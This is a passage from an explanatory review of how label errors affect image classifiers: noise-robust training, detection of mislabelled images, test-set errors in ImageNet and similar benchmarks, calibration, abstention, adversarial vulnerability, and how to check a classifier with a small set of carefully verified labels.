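About 38% of Clothing1M's labels are wrong, close to the rate in the worst CIFAR-10 labels, but noise-robust training improved accuracy much less on Clothing1M. DivideMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8%, and forward correction raised it from 68.9% to 69.8%. Patrini and colleagues reached 75.2% by training a ResNet-50 on just 50,000 clothing images with clean labels. All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet.

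Even with DivideMix, it took about 20 noisy labels to match one clean label. The information formula would predict fewer than three for 14 classes at this error rate if the errors were symmetric. Shopping sites may repeat the same mistakes for similar garments, which would explain much of the gap.

Combining the two sets worked best. Patrini and colleagues trained with forward correction on the million noisy labels, then fine-tuned the network on the 50,000 clean ones, and accuracy reached 80.4%. That was 10.5 points higher than with forward correction on the noisy labels alone, and 5.2 points higher than with the clean set alone.

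DivideMix did better on pictures from web searches. On 50 classes from WebVision, it scored 77.3%, 12 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. Li and colleagues give no result for standard training on these classes, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy DivideMix recovered.

There was much less accuracy to recover on the ostracod images, where only about 5.6% of the checked images had problems. Hu and colleagues compared standard training with a dozen alternatives, all using networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives results for ResNet-50, with F1 averaged over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Co-teaching+ uses two networks that select training examples for each other, and PLM learns from cropped parts of each image.

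| Training method | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 96.2% | 78.2% |
| PLM | 96.8% | 73.5% |
| Confident learning | 95.2% | 71.5% |
| DivideMix | 95.5% | 54.9% |

No method improved accuracy by more than a point, and all of them lowered F1. DivideMix lost only half a point of accuracy but almost 25 points of F1, so it became much worse at recognising the rare classes. A network learns slowly from a class with few images, so those images have high losses, and DivideMix probably treated many of their correct labels as wrong. Du warns that dropping high-loss images can remove rare patterns in the same way.

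Loss correction did badly too. The researchers supplied a transition matrix based on their own checks, but accuracy was only 84.2% on a reduced set of 51 classes. They think this suggests that the errors depend on more than the class.

### Telling hard images from wrong labels

Hu and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could find the problems that experts had found in a fifth of the ostracod images. The simplest method did best. It trained 14 different network designs on nine tenths of the images, used them to classify the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. It flagged an image if fewer than half of the networks gave it the same label as the dataset did.

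| Detection method | Share of problems found | Share of flagged images with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 14 networks | 71% | 56% |
| Confident learning | 59% | 64% |
| Label's lead over other classes during training | 30% | 87% |
| Labels of similar images | 26–31% | 14–47% |

No method found most of the problems without also flagging many good images. The vote missed 29% of the problems, and almost half of the images it flagged were fine, so deleting every flagged image would have removed a lot of good data. An expert could still save time by checking only the flagged images. Confident learning can produce a list of images to check with less than a tenth of the computing the vote needed.

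In the catch-all class, where about three quarters of the labels were wrong, each method found only between 3% and 14% of the problems. Judging from the published rates, that class contained about a quarter of all the problems in the images checked. Without it, the vote found 92% of the problems. When most of the images in a class have the wrong label, a network learns the wrong meaning for the class name, and its predictions then match the wrong labels.

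A newer cleaning method also assumes that wrong labels are the minority. In *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, Liu, Jin and Han (2026) draw many random subsets of the training data and measure how well a classifier predicts the labels in each. A mislabelled example slightly raises the noise rate of every subset that includes it, so those subsets should have slightly higher error on average. The method needs no trusted labels, but the difference it relies on is tiny. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 200 of them mislabelled, the average noise rate differed by only 0.15 percentage points, and the researchers drew two million subsets to separate the mislabelled examples from the correctly labelled ones. Training a neural network on close to that many subsets would be impractical.

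### Trusted labels for tuning and checking

Noise-robust methods have settings that depend on the noise, and choosing those settings usually takes some trusted labels. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose how much weight DivideMix gives unlabelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best values ranged from 0 at a stated noise rate of 20% to 50 at 90%. Du decided how many pictures to drop by calculating the actual noise rate from the clean labels, although he suggests using prior knowledge or the distribution of losses instead. For Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues estimated the transition matrix from pictures that had both a noisy and a clean label.

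An advantage of loss correction is that tuning needs no further clean labels if its noise matrix is right, because the corrected loss can be measured on noisy validation labels. But a wrong matrix would distort the validation results as well as the training.

Anyone using such a method also needs correctly labelled test images from every class, including the rare ones, to check whether it has helped. On the ostracods, overall accuracy showed almost none of the harm that DivideMix did to rare classes.

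### Labels from a teacher network

A trained network, called the teacher, can replace each picture's label with a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. A new network, called the student, then learns to match these probabilities. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* that with enough soft labels, it hardly matters which pictures the student sees.

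They trained ResNet-18 students on small subsets of ImageNet, chosen at random or by how difficult the pictures were. Some students learned from the ordinary labels, others from one soft label per picture, and others from a separate soft label for each altered copy of a picture. These are the accuracies with 100 pictures per class:

| Pictures chosen | Ordinary labels | One soft label per picture | A soft label for every altered copy |
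|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest | 12.8% | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| At random | 40.9% | 55.7% | 62.9% |
| Of the most suitable difficulty | 47.2% | 56.1% | 63.3% |

The accuracy gap between training on the hardest pictures and training on the most suitable ones shrank from 34 points to 4 with one soft label per picture, and to about 1 with many soft labels. Training on the full dataset with ordinary labels and the same amount of computing gave 65.9% accuracy.

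These comparisons varied which pictures were used and where the labels came from, but did not add wrong labels. They still suggest that a good teacher can protect a student from errors in the student's own training set, because the teacher's soft labels replace the original ones. ImageNet's hardest pictures are probably mislabelled more often than the others, yet with these labels they became almost as useful.

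But the teacher had already learned from the full ImageNet dataset, where most labels are correct. A teacher trained on labels with consistent mistakes would pass those mistakes on, as BiomedCLIP did when it labelled medical images. Soft labels can therefore save a lot of labelling for someone who already has an accurate classifier for the same classes. Anyone else still needs clean labels to train the teacher.

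## How do label errors affect the reliability of a classifier in use?

Label errors can make a classifier unreliable in ways that its accuracy score does not show. Wrong test labels usually lower the measured accuracy of a good classifier, but they can raise that of a classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes. Wrong training labels can make a classifier's confidence scores misleading, concentrate its mistakes in one class, and make the classifier easier to fool with tiny changes to an image. A few hundred test images with carefully checked labels are enough to find much of this damage, but vulnerability to tiny changes needs a separate test.

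### Errors in the test set

Suppose a classifier is right about a share a of all pictures, and the test labels have symmetric noise at rate η. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − η) + (1 − a) · η/(K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. The first term covers pictures that both the classifier and the label get right. The second covers pictures on which both are wrong and happen to name the same class. A classifier that is 95% accurate therefore scores about 89% when 6% of the test labels are wrong.

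Anyone who knows the noise rate η can recover the true accuracy by subtracting η/(K − 1) from the score and dividing the result by 1 − ηK/(K − 1). Symmetric noise leaves the order of classifiers unchanged, and in this example it narrows the gaps between them by only about 7%. But it makes a good classifier's remaining mistakes hard to study. If a classifier is 99% accurate and 6% of the test labels are wrong, about six in seven of its apparent mistakes are label errors.

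Systematic label errors can make the worse of two classifiers score higher. Suppose again that 6% of the test labels are wrong. Classifier A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled pictures, but it has learned the annotators' habits and repeats half of their mistakes. Even if it gets the other half right, its true accuracy is 92.3%, and its score against the test labels is the same. Classifier B is right on 94% of all pictures and never repeats a wrong label, yet it scores only 88.4%.

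Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. These are the six image sets:

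| Test set | Images | Labels flagged | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 2,360 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50 million | 6.8 million | 10.1% |

The estimates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts reviewed a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images, they found a problem with 16% of them, so the researchers put the true error rate near 20%. That figure includes images that were labelled correctly but also showed another class, which made up more than half of the unflagged problem cases. Without those cases, the experts' results imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels were wrong.

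The study is best known for finding that smaller networks could overtake larger ones once the labels were corrected. On the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers agreed on a different label, NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a smaller one, went from last to first. The ranking hardly changed on the whole test set, because these images made up only 2.9% of it. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share rose to 9%.

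The method probably exaggerates this reversal. The algorithm used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet images, and the corrected labels were ones it suggested and the workers confirmed. Networks similar to ResNet-50 were therefore likely to do well on these images. ResNet-18 has the same basic design, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

### ImageNet with new labels

The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues avoids most of this problem because seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation images, not just the suspicious ones. They drew a box around every object from the class list that a person would notice at first glance. A third of the images showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none. An earlier relabelling of 625 of the 1,000 classes, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), found similar shares, roughly 40% and 5%.

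The table gives the accuracy of six models on the images that show at least one class. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models that accept text and images. The two SigLIP models were trained on images paired with text, and the last two models were trained on ImageNet's own labels. The last two columns cover only images that show a single class.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Original label right | Original label wrong |
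|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 43.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

The original labels understated the general-purpose models' accuracy by five to six points and EVA-02's by almost nothing. Part of the increase under the new labels comes from more lenient scoring, since they accept any class in the picture, but this doesn't explain EVA-02's high score on the original labels. About 8.6% of those labels were wrong, so if EVA-02's mistakes had been unrelated to the label errors, it would have scored about 83.5%. According to the published counts, it must have given the same wrong answer as the original label on at least a third of the mislabelled images. It presumably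 learned these mistakes from the training set, which came from the same labelling process.

The new labels therefore support the claim that networks learn annotators' habits, but they give little reason to expect small networks to outperform large ones. EVA-02, the larger network, scored only about one point lower than EfficientNetV2 on images whose original label was wrong, and three points higher on the rest. EfficientNetV2 would be more accurate overall only if mislabelled images made up more than 70% of the test set.

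Label errors are a worse problem in test sets made of difficult images. Their makers often keep only the images that existing classifiers get wrong, and a correct prediction counts as wrong when the label is wrong. Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and compared the results with the new labels. All 66 failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear new annotation had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were the kind of image that makers of hard test sets want, a correctly labelled picture of a single class in which no classifier correctly identified anything.

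Guo matched about half of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a published test set, to ImageNet originals and found that 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how the scores are corrected. Adding the newly found classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that had newly found classes, accepting only those classes raised it only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model lost credit for answers that had matched wrong labels. The ten best models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

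### Stated confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. A classifier is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Users rely on calibration when they accept confident answers and send the others to a person.

Noisy training labels can make a classifier underconfident or overconfident. With 20% symmetric noise, a network that learned only the patterns common to each class's images would be about 80% confident in its answers but right far more often. A network that has memorised its labels can be confidently wrong about new images that resemble mislabelled ones.

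Khan and Misri found the first effect in their text classifier. They also calculated the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, regardless of whether the confidence is too high or too low.

| Training labels | Average confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
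| 10% symmetric noise | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric noise | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% changed to the most confusable option | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% label noise, the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident, but its calibration error was slightly lower than with clean labels, so someone who checked only that error would have missed the change. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single run. Wrong training labels may have caused the change, but so may the noisy labels that the researchers used to adjust the classifier's confidence after training.

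Calibrating a classifier on mislabelled data can make its confidence too low. If a classifier that is right 95% of the time is calibrated on ten-class data with 20% symmetric noise, it will agree with only 76% of the labels, so calibration will lower its average confidence to about 76%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) avoids this by estimating the true accuracy within each confidence group, using the same kind of correction as for a noisy test score. The method needs only the average noise rate in each group, not a list of the wrong labels. But it assumes symmetric noise that is equally common everywhere, whereas human annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous pictures, which are likely to be in the low-confidence groups.

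*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) combines labels from several annotators and corrects for each one's error rates, so it depends on accurate estimates of those rates. *LWCal* (2026), a method for tabular data, gives less weight to labels that conflict with the classifier's own scores. If the classifier is confidently wrong, the method could discount the correct labels that would reveal the mistake.

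### Knowing when not to answer

A classifier may also be given pictures that belong to none of its classes, and a reliable one should not assign them a class. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (Barreto de Farias and de Castro, 2025) tested how label noise affects this ability, using a method called BCOPS. BCOPS gives a set of possible classes for each picture instead of a single answer, and is designed to include the true class in the set 95% of the time. If no class fits well enough, the set is empty, which counts as abstaining.

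In one experiment, a classifier that can abstain was trained on about 36,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested on digits from 0 to 9. It should have abstained on every 6, 7, 8 and 9. When a growing share of the training images were given random labels, the abstention rate on these unfamiliar digits dropped significantly within the first 10% of noise. The same happened in two experiments with artificial data. This is probably because a few wrong labels make each class look more varied, so an unfamiliar digit seems to fit at least one of them.

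Checking the method's main guarantee would not have revealed the drop in abstention, because the sets for familiar digits still contained the true class at least 95% of the time, slightly more often than before. The researchers suspect that the method was listing most of the classes, which makes it easy to include the right one but gives the user little information. Abstention partly recovered at higher noise rates, so it did not fall steadily as noise increased. The experiments used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and neural networks trained on photographs may not behave the same way.

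### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial change is a small alteration to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, meant to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial error is the share of test pictures a classifier gets wrong after such a change, including those it would get wrong without it.

An attacker can exploit wrong labels that a network has memorised. Suppose 10,000 training pictures fall into 100 equally common groups of near-identical pictures, and 1% of the labels are wrong at random. Each group then has one wrong label on average, and about 63% of the groups have at least one. A network that has memorised every label gives the wrong answer for each mislabelled picture. An attacker can turn any other picture in the group into the mislabelled one with only a small change, so about 63% of all pictures are open to attack. With 5% of the labels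 wrong, more than 99% are. Accuracy on unaltered pictures can still be close to perfect, provided that each wrong answer applies only to a tiny area around the mislabelled picture.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2021), Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues proved a general version of this argument for any classifier that fits all its noisy labels. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) had already argued that such classifiers must have many adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues also tested the idea on 4,000 artificial training pictures, made by adding random speckle to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They gave some of these pictures the wrong label.

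With very light speckle, the network could not tell the copies apart well enough to memorise their labels, and it was hard to fool. With moderate speckle, it began to memorise the wrong labels, and its adversarial error rose rapidly even though its error on unaltered test pictures stayed very low. Most successful attacks moved a picture close to mislabelled training pictures of the other digit. Stopping training early helped, because the network was much harder to fool before it memorised the wrong labels.

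On the full MNIST set and on CIFAR-10 with three standard networks, adversarial error also rose sharply as the share of random labels grew, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, roughly estimate from the published curves how large a change to each pixel raised adversarial error to 80% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. With 10% random labels, the change was up to 0.4% of the brightness range, about one step on the usual 256-level scale. With 70% random labels, a quarter of that was enough. The 70% result is weaker evidence about attacks than it seems, because a network that has memorised so many random labels also gets most unaltered pictures wrong.

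Paleka and Sanyal also tested human errors, training a ResNet-34 on the CIFAR labels from paid workers until it had fitted them all. At the same noise rate, the network was less vulnerable to attack when trained on human errors than on symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, where 9% of the majority-vote labels were wrong, it was almost as hard to fool as a network trained on clean labels. Human errors lower peak accuracy more than random ones, however. Paleka and Sanyal's explanation for the lower vulnerability is that people tend to mislabel unusual pictures. Few other pictures are close to an unusual one, so an attacker can seldom exploit the error.

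Theory does not yet explain how large the effect is. Paleka and Sanyal proved that with enough training data, label noise makes at least a quarter of all pictures vulnerable in any classifier that fits its labels. For MNIST, their theorem could require more than 10<sup>784</sup> images, yet the experiments showed a strong effect with tens of thousands. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the way neural networks learn spreads the influence of each wrong label further than the theorem assumes. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found a more extreme effect in a simpler setting, linear models that predict numbers and fit noisy training values exactly. Under certain conditions, the ordinary error approaches zero as the training set grows, while the ratio of the error under attack to the size of the allowed change grows without limit.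 Without noise in the training values, the ratio does not grow without limit.

Networks trained on clean labels are also vulnerable to attack, so cleaning the labels would not make a network safe. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures, is a more direct defence and also discourages memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, a network trained in the ordinary way fitted every label, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had wrong labels. But the full training set would have contained about 8,100 wrong labels, so the adversarially trained network apparently still learned most of them. Adversarial training also tends to ignore rare but correctly labelled pictures, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

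*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) offers another reason for the weakness. Three kinds of network trained on photographs of objects relied more on fragile image features as the share of random labels rose.

### When an average hides one class

Label errors that fall mainly on one class can do serious harm while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a tumour, and annotators miss the tumour in 200 of them but label every other scan correctly. Only 2% of the labels are wrong, but a classifier that learned to repeat these mistakes and made no others would miss 40% of the scans with tumours while still being 98% accurate overall.

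| Measure | Using the original labels | Using correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 98% |
| Healthy scans recognised | 100% | 100% |
| Tumours found | 100% | 60% |

The classifier misses 200 of the 500 tumours. Overall accuracy does not show this, even when the test labels are correct. The results for each class do, but only with correct labels, because the original labels mark the missed tumours as healthy. The same could happen to one group of patients, for example if most of the wrong labels came from a single hospital.

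In the chest X-ray experiment by Xu and colleagues, adding an AI model's labels improved the average result but made the classifier worse at recognising scans with no finding. Evidence that ordinary human labelling errors harm particular groups of patients is harder to find, partly because few medical datasets have a second, more reliable set of labels for comparison.

Some developers try to protect important classes by limiting particular errors, such as missing no more than 5% of tumours, and then minimising the other errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that such limits can't be relied on when labels are noisy, because the classifier meets them for the noisy labels and not for the true classes. Suppose a fifth of the scans labelled "tumour" are actually healthy, and look like any other healthy scan. To flag 95% of the scans with that label, a classifier that finds every tumour must also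 flag three quarters of the mislabelled scans, and therefore about three quarters of all healthy scans. The limit then protects patients with tumours but causes a huge number of false alarms. If annotators had overlooked certain kinds of tumour instead, the classifier could meet the limit on the noisy labels and still miss more than 5% of tumours.

Zhang and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to tell from noisy labels alone how many are wrong, because different combinations of true classes and labelling errors can produce exactly the same data. Their method avoids this problem by assuming that the classes have a particular mathematical relationship and that errors depend only on the true class. Where those assumptions are doubtful, someone has to check some of the labels.

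### Checking a classifier before relying on it

A small test set with reliable labels gives a better estimate of accuracy than a large one with many errors. If a classifier is 95% accurate, 500 randomly chosen images with correct labels will usually give an estimate within two points of that. A set of 50,000 images with 6% symmetric label noise gives a very precise estimate that is almost six points too low. The large set is still useful for comparing two similar classifiers if its errors are random, since 500 images are too few to detect a one-point difference reliably.

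Checking 500 images is feasible for many projects. The experts who reviewed ImageNet labels for Northcutt and colleagues averaged 67 seconds per image. At that rate, two experts could each check 500 images in a little over nine hours. Medical images could take much longer.

The images checked for label errors should be a random sample, not just those an algorithm flags. In the ImageNet review, flagged images were 2.6 times as likely as others to have a problem, but unflagged images accounted for about three quarters of all problems because there were so many more of them. Correcting only the flagged labels also tends to favour classifiers similar to the one that flagged them.

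Rare classes need extra images, because a random sample of 500 scans from the invented example would include only about 25 tumours. The errors are all among the scans labelled "healthy", about one in 49 of which shows a tumour, so choosing more scans labelled "tumour" would not help. Finding enough of these mislabelled tumours by hand would mean checking thousands of scans, so it would be more practical to use an independent record, such as later biopsy results.

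Having at least two people label each test image independently shows how far to trust the label checks. The experts reviewing ImageNet agreed on 77% of the images at first and had to discuss the rest. Guo compared the 2026 relabelling with one from 2020 and found that they matched on whether the original label was right for 86% of images. If the two were equally reliable and their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong for roughly 8% of images, not far below the 11% to 16% of labels marked as wrong. High agreement is less informative than low agreement, because annotators who share a misconception also agree.

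AI models can help people check labels but cannot yet replace them. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check labels and counted an image as mislabelled when both models flagged its label as wrong. On ImageNet images that many classifiers had misclassified, this method found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. On a random sample, it found only 47% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult pictures, a human annotator judged 14 of 140 labels to be wrong, and the two models together caught one of them.
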